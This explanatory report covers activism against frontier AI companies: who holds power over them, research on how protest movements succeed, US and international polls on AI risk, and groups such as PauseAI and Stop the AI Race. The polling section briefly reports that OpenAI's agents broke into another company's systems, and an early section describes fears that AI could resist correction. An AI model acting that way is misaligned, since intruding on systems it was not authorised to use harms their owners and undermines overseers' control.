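# Public opposition to frontier AI companies: protest, public opinion and the limits of activism outside the courts

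## Who decides what AI companies do, and how can outsiders reach them?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models, which can write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Engineers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city.

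Opposition to AI companies has grown since 2023, but opponents have different worries. Some fear loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims that nobody chose and resists correction, in the worst case causing human extinction. Others think first of misuse, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological weapon. Many expect to lose their jobs. Some worry that a handful of companies, or the governments that command them, will gain power no one can check. People who live near data centres tend to talk about electricity bills and water. "AI risk" covers all of these harms, which makes polls harder to interpret, because a person who tells a pollster that she worries about AI may be thinking of her job rather than human extinction.

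The demands vary as well. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more capable models. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop if the other leading companies credibly do the same. Stop AI, formed in California in 2024, wants a permanent legal ban on artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Other campaigners want to ban superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in such work.

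Outside activism means trying to change what companies or governments do without having a formal say in the decision and without suing. Its methods range from letters and marches to civil disobedience, which means deliberately, openly and non-violently breaking a law in protest, for example by blocking an entrance and accepting arrest. Marches and blockades do not bind a company, so they work only if someone with the power to decide responds. It therefore matters who those people are and whether they must listen.

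### Who can say yes or no

| Decider | Power over the company | Must it answer an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and board | Start, delay or stop the training of a model; set the company's safety rules | No |
| Investors | Withhold money; vote their shares; replace directors | No |
| Employees | Refuse work, resign or speak out | No |
| Customers | Cancel or buy elsewhere; large buyers can bargain over terms | No |
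| Local planning body | Permit or refuse a data centre, where the law requires its consent | It must decide the application and usually hear residents first |
| Legislature | Pass laws that bind every company in its territory | No |
| Regulator | Write and enforce rules within the powers the legislature gave it | In part: a US federal agency must respond to a formal petition for a rule, but may decline to investigate |
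| State attorney general | Sue a company that breaks state law; supervise charities | No |
| Court | Order a company to act or to stop; award damages | Yes, if someone files a case, though the answer may be a dismissal |

Suppose a woman in a small American town reads that a company has begun training a model more capable than any before it. She thinks the model is too dangerous to build and wants the training stopped. The same company has also applied to build a data centre outside her town.

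She starts with a letter to the chief executive and the board, who could stop the training immediately but are free to ignore her. Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they strike that balance. If anyone writes back, they will probably say that a rival would take the lead if one company stopped alone. The conditional pause is meant to meet that objection.

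She owns no shares, but she could buy some in a listed company such as Meta, or Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and try to put a proposal to the shareholders' meeting. Such votes are usually advisory, and the founders of both companies control most of the votes through special shares. Leaflets at the office gate might reach employees, who can have a great deal of influence if many of them act together, though one engineer's resignation changes little. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. She also cancels her subscription, which the company will not notice unless very many people, or a few very large customers, do the same.

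The county planning board is the first body that has to deal with her, because it must decide on the data centre and will normally hold a hearing where she can speak. Planning permission is a veto point, a stage at which an official body must approve a project and can refuse it. But the board rules on land, noise, traffic and water, and zoning law does not let it refuse a building because of a risk of human extinction. If it refuses on other grounds, the training carries on in a building somewhere else.

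Congress could pass a law stopping frontier AI training nationwide. Its members don't have to reply to constituents who ask for one, because the US Constitution protects the right to petition them but not a right to an answer. In Britain, by contrast, the government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. Legislators will want to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people relative to other issues, regardless of which side they take. State legislatures may be easier to reach, but federal law can preempt, or override, the laws they pass.

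Someone worried about future AI models can formally petition a federal agency for a new rule, and the agency must respond and give reasons if it refuses. But the agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and no federal statute so far requires a licence to train a model. State attorneys general accept complaints from anyone and choose which to pursue. They can act only if a company has broken a law, such as one against deceiving consumers, so a complaint based only on fear of a future model is not enough.

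An opponent's remaining option is to go to court. A judge must rule on her suit, but may well rule that she lacks standing, the requirement that a person who sues has suffered the kind of injury the law recognises, because the danger she describes lies in the future and threatens everyone equally. To get an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, she would have to establish standing and show that the company is breaking the law. If she blocked the company's door instead, she would come to court as a defendant and might plead the necessity defence, arguing that she had to break the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

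Outsiders rarely rely on asking alone, because the people who could most easily stop the training don't have to answer them, and most of the bodies that do have to answer have no power over it.

### Four routes of influence

People without a formal say can persuade the decider, impose costs on the decider, move voters, or set off a legal or official process.

Persuasion works only if the decision-maker is free to act and open to the argument. Campaigners trying to persuade AI companies start from an unusual position, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one company stopping alone would do any good.

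Imposing costs on a target means making its present course worse for it than a concession, which is a change that meets a demand at least in part. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on non-violent action, summarises the classic account by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who argued that when movements of poor people win, they do it by withholding what they normally contribute, such as work, rent or obedience to the law. By that measure, most AI protesters have little leverage, since few of them contribute more to the companies than a subscription. Employees have much more. Piven and Cloward also argued that such victories are fragile, because authorities make concessions to quiet a disturbance and withdraw them once it has died down. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni, 2008) compares this argument with rival accounts and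 finds no clear verdict in the research.

Whether disruption works seems to depend on the setting. In a study of homeless people's organisations that Fuller describes, Daniel Cress and David Snow found that disruptive groups succeeded where they had allies on the city council, and quieter groups succeeded where the city already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both advantages, its tactics made no difference. A movement's more extreme groups can also raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

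Campaigners who try to persuade voters hope that politicians who want re-election will follow public opinion. Giugni cites the sociologist Paul Burstein, who argued that where researchers find a direct effect of protest on policy, the effect shrinks or even disappears once they add the public's preferences to their models. This gives some reason to think either that much of protest's influence works through public opinion or that protest gets credit for the effects of public opinion. If a march changed people's minds and this led to a change in the law, the march mattered, but a statistical model that holds opinion constant will hide its effect.

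A complaint, a planning objection or a petition for a rule works differently again, because an official must settle it, while nobody has to answer an ordinary request. A legislative hearing is a looser version of this, since it puts a subject on the agenda but a bill may not follow. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, the number of congressional hearings on women, ethnic minorities and the elderly rose greatly in the 1960s and 1970s in response to the movements of the time.

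In practice the routes overlap. If the woman's objection delays the data centre for a year, an official process has imposed a cost. Giugni describes three models of how movements influence policy. In the direct model, the movement brings about the change without outside support. In the indirect model, it first wins over allies or the public, who then bring about the change. The joint model requires a strong movement and a favourable outside condition at the same time. He considers the main insight of recent research to be that a movement's influence depends on such outside help. Most of that research concerns governments, however. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* builds a theory of how movements produce political change and expressly excludes strikes and boycotts against corporations, so it applies to a company's decision about training only by analogy.

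### What counts as success

The best-known attempt to measure success is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), in which the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945, drawn at random from a much longer list. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, describes the two tests Gamson applied to each group. The first, acceptance, was whether the group's antagonist came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second, new advantages, was whether the people the group acted for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath.

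In Gamson's terms, a group that wins both acceptance and advantages has won a full response, and a group that wins neither has collapsed. A company that invites its critics to a safety forum every few months but doesn't change how it trains its models has granted acceptance without advantages, which Gamson called co-optation. A company that drops a contested project but refuses to meet its opponents has granted advantages without acceptance, which he called preemption. His term is unrelated to federal preemption of state law.

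By Fuller's count, 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. Groups did better if they had a single demand, offered selective incentives (benefits reserved for people who take part), were centralised and bureaucratic, or avoided splits. Groups that wanted to displace their opponent did badly. American unions that sought concessions from employers had some success, while early labour groups that wanted workers to take over the companies had none. Gamson also found that groups that used violence succeeded more often, and groups that suffered it succeeded less often. He did not take this as proof that violence works, because a group may turn violent when it already senses that it is winning.

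Researchers have long disputed how far to trust these results. Giugni's 1994 review lists three criticisms: Gamson compared two variables at a time, so he could not tell which of several causes mattered; trade unions made up a large part of the sample; and one group's success may have depended on another's. Three later teams reanalysed his data with better statistics and largely confirmed his findings, especially that splits and aiming at displacement hurt a group's chances. Jack Goldstone, however, concluded from the same data that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that groups tended to win during national crises. The finding on violence is the least certain. Studies of strikes in the United States and Italy linked violence to failure, but one in France linked it to success.

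Gamson's result on displacement is the most directly relevant to AI. A demand for safety tests or a conditional pause leaves a company and its managers in place. A ban would end the project for which several of the companies say they exist. That is not quite the replacement of an opponent that Gamson had in mind, but it is much closer to it than the smaller demands are. His evidence suggests that campaigners who want a ban will have the hardest time.

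Even with a clear definition, a study's conclusion can depend on what it measures. Kolb gives the example of two studies of the civil rights movement and equal employment law. Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. A movement can also miss its stated goal and still achieve something. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, never won the $200 a month it wanted for every American aged sixty or over, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935.

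### Did the pressure cause the change?

Gamson's two tests record what a group gained, but they cannot show that the group's efforts caused the gain. Attribution means judging whether protest caused a decision or whether the decider would have made it anyway. Giugni and Bosi (2012), in *The impact of protest movements on the establishment*, regard it as the most fundamental problem in the field. Suppose that, a month after a march on its offices, a company postpones training a model. Four questions help to judge whether the march caused the delay.

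If a company decided on a delay before anyone marched, the march did not cause it. Similarly, Black voter turnout in the American South rose dramatically during the civil rights movement, but *The Outcomes of Social Movements* points out that three-quarters of the rise came before either the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so those laws can't explain most of it. Showing that a protest came before a decision proves much less, since many things happen in the month before any decision. Giugni and Bosi note that effects may take years or decades to appear, for instance when former activists rise to positions of authority, so a long gap doesn't rule out a protest's influence.

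Decision-makers' public statements are weak evidence of whether a protest influenced them. Executives may deny that they gave way, to avoid inviting more marches, or may thank their critics for a change they had already planned for commercial reasons. Board minutes, internal messages and testimony under oath are stronger evidence. Kolb insists that a causal claim needs an account of the process linking protest to outcome, not just a correlation between them. For the postponed model, this would mean knowing who in the company noticed the march, who raised it at which meeting, and what the others had planned to do before then.

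Something other than protest may be enough to explain a company's decision. The company may have been short of chips, or its last model may have failed a safety test. Kolb lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties among the alternatives to protest as explanations of political change. Often several causes push the same way, in which case protest contributed but nobody can say how much. Fuller gives the example of American attitudes to gender, which changed in the 1970s during the feminist movement, but also while more women were taking paid jobs.

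Comparing a targeted company with rivals that faced no protest can help show whether the protest mattered. If three such rivals postpone their models in the same month as the targeted company, some shared cause is probably at work, whereas the protesters' claim is stronger if only the targeted company does so. Giugni and Bosi favour this kind of comparison, for example across countries, but warn that it still does not cleanly separate a movement's influence from that of other political actors. The comparison is weak for frontier AI because there are only a few companies, and protesters may target the one they think most likely to yield. Executives also watch what happens to their competitors, so a march outside one company's office can worry people at all of them.

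## What does the public think about AI risk, and how much does it matter to them?

Campaigners who hope to reach politicians through voters need people to agree with them and to care enough for politicians to notice. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of U.S. adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent feel more excited than concerned, and 37 percent feel both equally. Pew, a non-partisan organization in Washington, surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

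Polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. In February 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figures were 64, 27 and 8 percent in a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. In January about 60 percent of voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and in May 71 percent of Americans gave YouGov (2026) much the same answer. The answers on offer make a small difference. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. The AP-NORC figures add up to 99 percent, which leaves almost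 no room for such a group, and people without a firm view may well choose "about right" when they have to pick something.

These numbers hardly changed over the summer, even though OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos have asked the same question since March. The share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in the poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The margin of error is 3 points, so the rise may be noise. In the poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown, so inattention doesn't explain the stability. More likely, most of the people whom such news would alarm were already alarmed.

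### How many people fear extinction?

Between a quarter and two-thirds of Americans appear to fear that AI could end humanity, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the highest figure, from a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest, from a poll by The Argument, a political magazine. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 also found a high figure (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). An ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, which began four days later, found that about half that share had a similar fear (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

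| Poll | Respondents | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 (CNA) | Registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62 percent yes |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | Adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33 percent "high risk" |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27 percent likely |
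| YouGov, July 2023 (Kestin and Soares) | 1,001 voters | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 70 percent agree |

The answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten can believe that it could happen, that it isn't likely, and that governments should work to prevent it. So a campaigner who cites 62 percent and a sceptic who cites 27 percent may be describing the same voters.

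The format of the 2023 question also favored agreement, because people tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads them one. But that tendency can't fully explain the result. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the identical statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed, so who answers can evidently matter as much as what the pollster asks.

The Reuters/Ipsos result was roughly the same in August 2025, almost a year before the incidents at OpenAI, so this fear, too, seems to have been widespread already.

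### Slower, but not stopped

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. The other third were unsure or didn't answer. When the same respondents were asked which was more important for the United States, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Support was 18 points higher when the question offered "safe and responsible" instead of "slower", and nearly everyone had an opinion. In December 2025, Fox News gave voters a starker choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred the careful approach (*Voters say go slow on AI development*).

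CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes are hard to satisfy unless China slows down too, so a conditional pause would seem to fit public opinion better than a halt by one company or one country.

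Support for a pause looks much stronger in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause "until safety is proven", and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. That wording makes a pause sound like testing a new drug, which few people oppose. CBS's respondents were considering stopping AI altogether, including the medical discoveries many of them hope it will make. Neither result is a good measure of support for a ban on superintelligence, which would not affect today's chatbots.

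A poll's funder matters here mainly because it chooses the questions. Pew and university centres have no campaign to promote, and news organisations pay for most of the other polls in this section, mostly to get a story. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute want stricter rules. Their samples may be as good as anyone's, but they have reason to make a pause sound as attractive as possible when they ask about it.

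### Regulation by a government few people trust

A majority of Americans want more regulation in every major poll on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those surveyed, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. In the ABC poll in October, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough.

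Most Americans don't trust the government or the companies to handle AI well. In another Pew survey, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) gives one reason for the distrust, which is that large majorities think the companies promote AI to gain power and to replace workers.

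Poll answers about who should be in charge of AI depend heavily on the options offered. Fox News offered voters the tech industry, state governments, Congress, the president or no regulation. The industry came first with 28 percent, just ahead of the states (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), even though most people distrust tech companies. The Future of Life Institute's list included scientific organisations and national regulatory agencies, and technology companies came fourth. Annenberg asked only whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead, and 52 percent chose the federal government while 15 percent chose the states, although Congress had trailed the states in the Fox poll. Americans apparently like the idea of a national regulator, which Congress would have to create, more than they like Congress itself.

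### Who worries more

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies between polls. In a YouGov poll in late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in October, the figures were about three-quarters and one-half. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax and spoke against slowing down, which may have widened the gap, though the two polls also differ in wording and method. In ABC's poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans said the risk of extinction was high. Most voters in both parties supported stricter rules in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, with 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans in favor.

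Women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls. The results by age are mixed. Older people were more likely than the young to say AI is moving too fast in Fox's January poll, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The age pattern is clearer on questions about AI's wider effects. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of under-30s called AI bad for society, against 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. In Pew's polling, concern among older adults rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but among under-30s it has kept climbing, to 55 percent.

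Lack of experience with AI doesn't explain young people's pessimism about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were the most pessimistic, with 54 percent expecting it to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But only 15 percent of under-30s were non-users, compared with 34 percent of people over 65, and the under-30s were still much more pessimistic. Young people may be more pessimistic because they expect to spend more of their working lives competing with AI.

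The best international comparison comes from Public First, a British research firm that polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. British campaigners therefore face a public that leans the same way as America's, though less strongly. An international agreement to slow AI development would need support from governments whose citizens are much more optimistic.

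### How much AI matters beside other things

People can tell pollsters that AI may kill everyone and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves roughly 2 percent who did both.

Gallup (2026) measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, so they tend to name whatever is already on their minds. In September 2026, 31 percent named an economic problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Another common answer is the government, which even 19 percent of Republicans named in February. Someone who answers "jobs" because she expects to lose hers to AI may be counted in the economic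 total, so the question can understate how much AI matters to people.

AI ranks much higher among people's concerns when a survey lists it as an option. Each year Chapman University in California shows Americans a long list of possible fears and asks how afraid they are of each. In its spring 2026 survey of more than 1,200 people, 51.9 percent feared AI harming the political process and 49.7 percent feared AI harming the economy, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. Those fears ranked third and seventh, and corrupt officials came first, as usual, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The margin of error is almost 4 points, though, so third to tenth place are practically tied. Chapman had also never asked about AI before, so the survey cannot show that fear of it has risen.

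People also seem to think of AI as a problem for later. In Public First's survey, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 voters in March 2026 and found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. But the firm concluded that voters did not see job losses from AI as an immediate threat.

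Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the salience of AI will stay low until people see its effects in their own lives, and may then rise very fast. He compares it with abortion, because polls gave little warning of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. The comparison is plausible but untested. The Argument conducted its poll before the July incidents, so we can't tell from its 6 percent figure whether they made AI a more pressing issue.

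Which AI worries rank highest depends on which ones a poll asks about. ABC's respondents rated five risks separately, and 73 percent rated the risk of AI hacking secure computers as high, followed by job losses (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent), economic inequality (54 percent) and extinction (33 percent). When Annenberg asked about effects over the next ten years, 69 percent expected harm to privacy, 61 percent to children's safety online, 58 percent to jobs and 38 percent to household utility costs. (It asked about utility costs in the spring and the other three in the summer.) The exception was medical research, which 57 percent expected AI to benefit.

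Yet in an early 2026 poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and only 21 percent named job losses. Respondents to that poll had to pick a top concern, and at least two of the choices were about electricity. Someone mildly worried about everything would come across quite differently in the three polls.

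Loss of control comes up often when people describe their AI fears in their own way. Many of Public First's respondents imagined AI "taking control". *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) found the same theme in the fears of 330 Americans, though that is a small sample of people who take online surveys for pay.

More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear for their own. Pew found that 71 percent thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Annenberg asked in the spring about a milder harm, losing a job or having hours cut because of AI, and about 41 percent of people with jobs were at least somewhat worried.

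### Can an evening's argument change minds?

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

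Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same questions before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent because respondents chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of two adjacent ranges. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 percent before Soares spoke to 96 percent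 afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

People who attend an evening talk based on a book with that title are not typical of the public. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, while AI researchers in 2023 gave 5 percent in answer to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. The 96 percent figure is therefore almost no evidence of what Americans in general think.

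Although the audience was self-selected, the surveys show that its members changed their answers. It is harder to explain why, because there was no control group of similar people who filled in the survey twice without hearing Soares in between. Only about an hour separated the two surveys, so outside news is an unlikely cause, and something about the evening probably did move people. It might have been the arguments, a wish to please the speaker, or the company of a sympathetic crowd. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the results overstate the effect. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin surveyed people straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

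If the effect is real, it should encourage campaigners who hold public meetings, since the least informed people changed their views most. Campaigners would still face the larger problem that most voters who already think extinction is likely don't treat AI as a priority.

### From worry to action

None of the results above gives the share of worried people who have contacted an official, donated to a campaign or joined a protest. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed Americans about their willingness to engage with the science of AI, but that is much milder than pressuring a company. The closest figure to an estimate of the most motivated group is the roughly 2 percent who think extinction is likely and rank AI among their top two issues. Among America's roughly 170 million registered voters, that would be more than three million people. They would be a tiny share of the electorate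 but a very large pool of possible activists, although a poll answer doesn't guarantee that any of them would take part.

Polls on AI use give some idea of how many people are boycotting it. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March 2026, and 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). But Americans also used AI more over the same year. The share who used it to research topics of interest rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who had never used it fell from 33 to 27 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

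AI use may have begun to fall. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in the spring of 2026 to 16 percent in the summer, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Most respondents answered both surveys, so the change is less likely to be due to chance than if the samples had been separate. But school holidays might explain some of the drop, and people can stop using a product for reasons other than protest.

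Few worried people act, probably in part because AI risk is a low priority for them, and perhaps also because they feel resigned to it. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans tend to see the development of advanced AI as inevitable, even though they want strong safeguards. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

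## Who is protesting, what do they demand and how many take part?

If the polls are right, more than three million American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction and rank it among their top two issues. The largest American march against AI companies so far drew about 400 people, by the highest count. Its organisers belong to a movement that began with an open letter in spring 2023.

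### From open letters to marches

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

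In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed. They probably found it easier to sign than the March letter because it didn't call for any specific action.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI the same month to campaign publicly for a halt. Its supporters were soon protesting in several countries at once. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places across six countries for 21 October 2023, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023) advertised another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an international AI safety summit.

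The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a time limit and was addressed first to companies, the statement set no end date and called for a ban that only governments could impose. It was also narrower, since companies could keep improving their chatbots as long as they did not try to build superintelligence.

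### The main groups

PauseAI, the oldest of the main protest groups, is active in more than 14 countries, mostly through national chapters that hold legal marches, train volunteers and lobby legislators. According to PauseAI (2026), its British chapter wants a global pause on frontier research until people know how to build powerful AI safely, and sees public support from chief executives as a first step towards binding international rules. The British chapter runs on about £100,000 a year, which is less than many engineers at frontier AI companies earn.

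Stop AI wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company that is building artificial general intelligence and ban the technology permanently. Its members practise civil disobedience, and some have gone on trial for it. But it also backed a legal march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, alongside PauseAI and several other groups. According to *San Francisco*, an article on the German Marxist-Leninist site rf-news, police closed streets for the marchers and there were no confrontations.

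Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, founded Stop the AI Race and led that march. The group's single demand, quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a conditional pause. The group usually protests by marching from one company's office to the next.

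Trazzi's group has since turned more towards governments. In July it called for an international agreement, including China, to stop the training of larger models while leaving existing ones in use (Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*). In September its marchers went on to San Francisco's City Hall and asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*). Trazzi said industry leaders had asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed. By November the group wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence at their summit in Shenzhen the following week (La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*).

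Pull the Plug is a British group that began at the end of 2025. Its founders are Frieda Lurken, who earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the population, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence and decides how AI should develop. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*, which invites people to the group's next march, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, data centres and environmental damage as grievances but does not mention extinction.

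Irreplaceable is the newest group and has the broadest backing. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 to press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It wants a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the walkout on 20 October, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race.

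Local organisers of the walkout had their own concerns. In Denver they wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). Students at Florida A&M University talked mainly about surveillance (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). In Boston the head of the state teachers' union called for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*, 2026).

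### Who would have to grant each demand

| Demand | Group | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Stop the AI Race | The chief executive of every leading company |
| Global pause until powerful AI can be made safe | PauseAI | The governments of all countries with leading AI companies, above all the United States and China |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Stop the AI Race, since autumn 2026 | The US and Chinese governments, plus two-thirds of the US Senate if the president submits it as a treaty |
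| Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Stop AI | Congress for American companies; other governments for the rest |
| Freeze until the public and Congress set rules | Irreplaceable | Congress, unless the companies freeze voluntarily |
| Binding citizens' assemblies | Pull the Plug | The UK Parliament |
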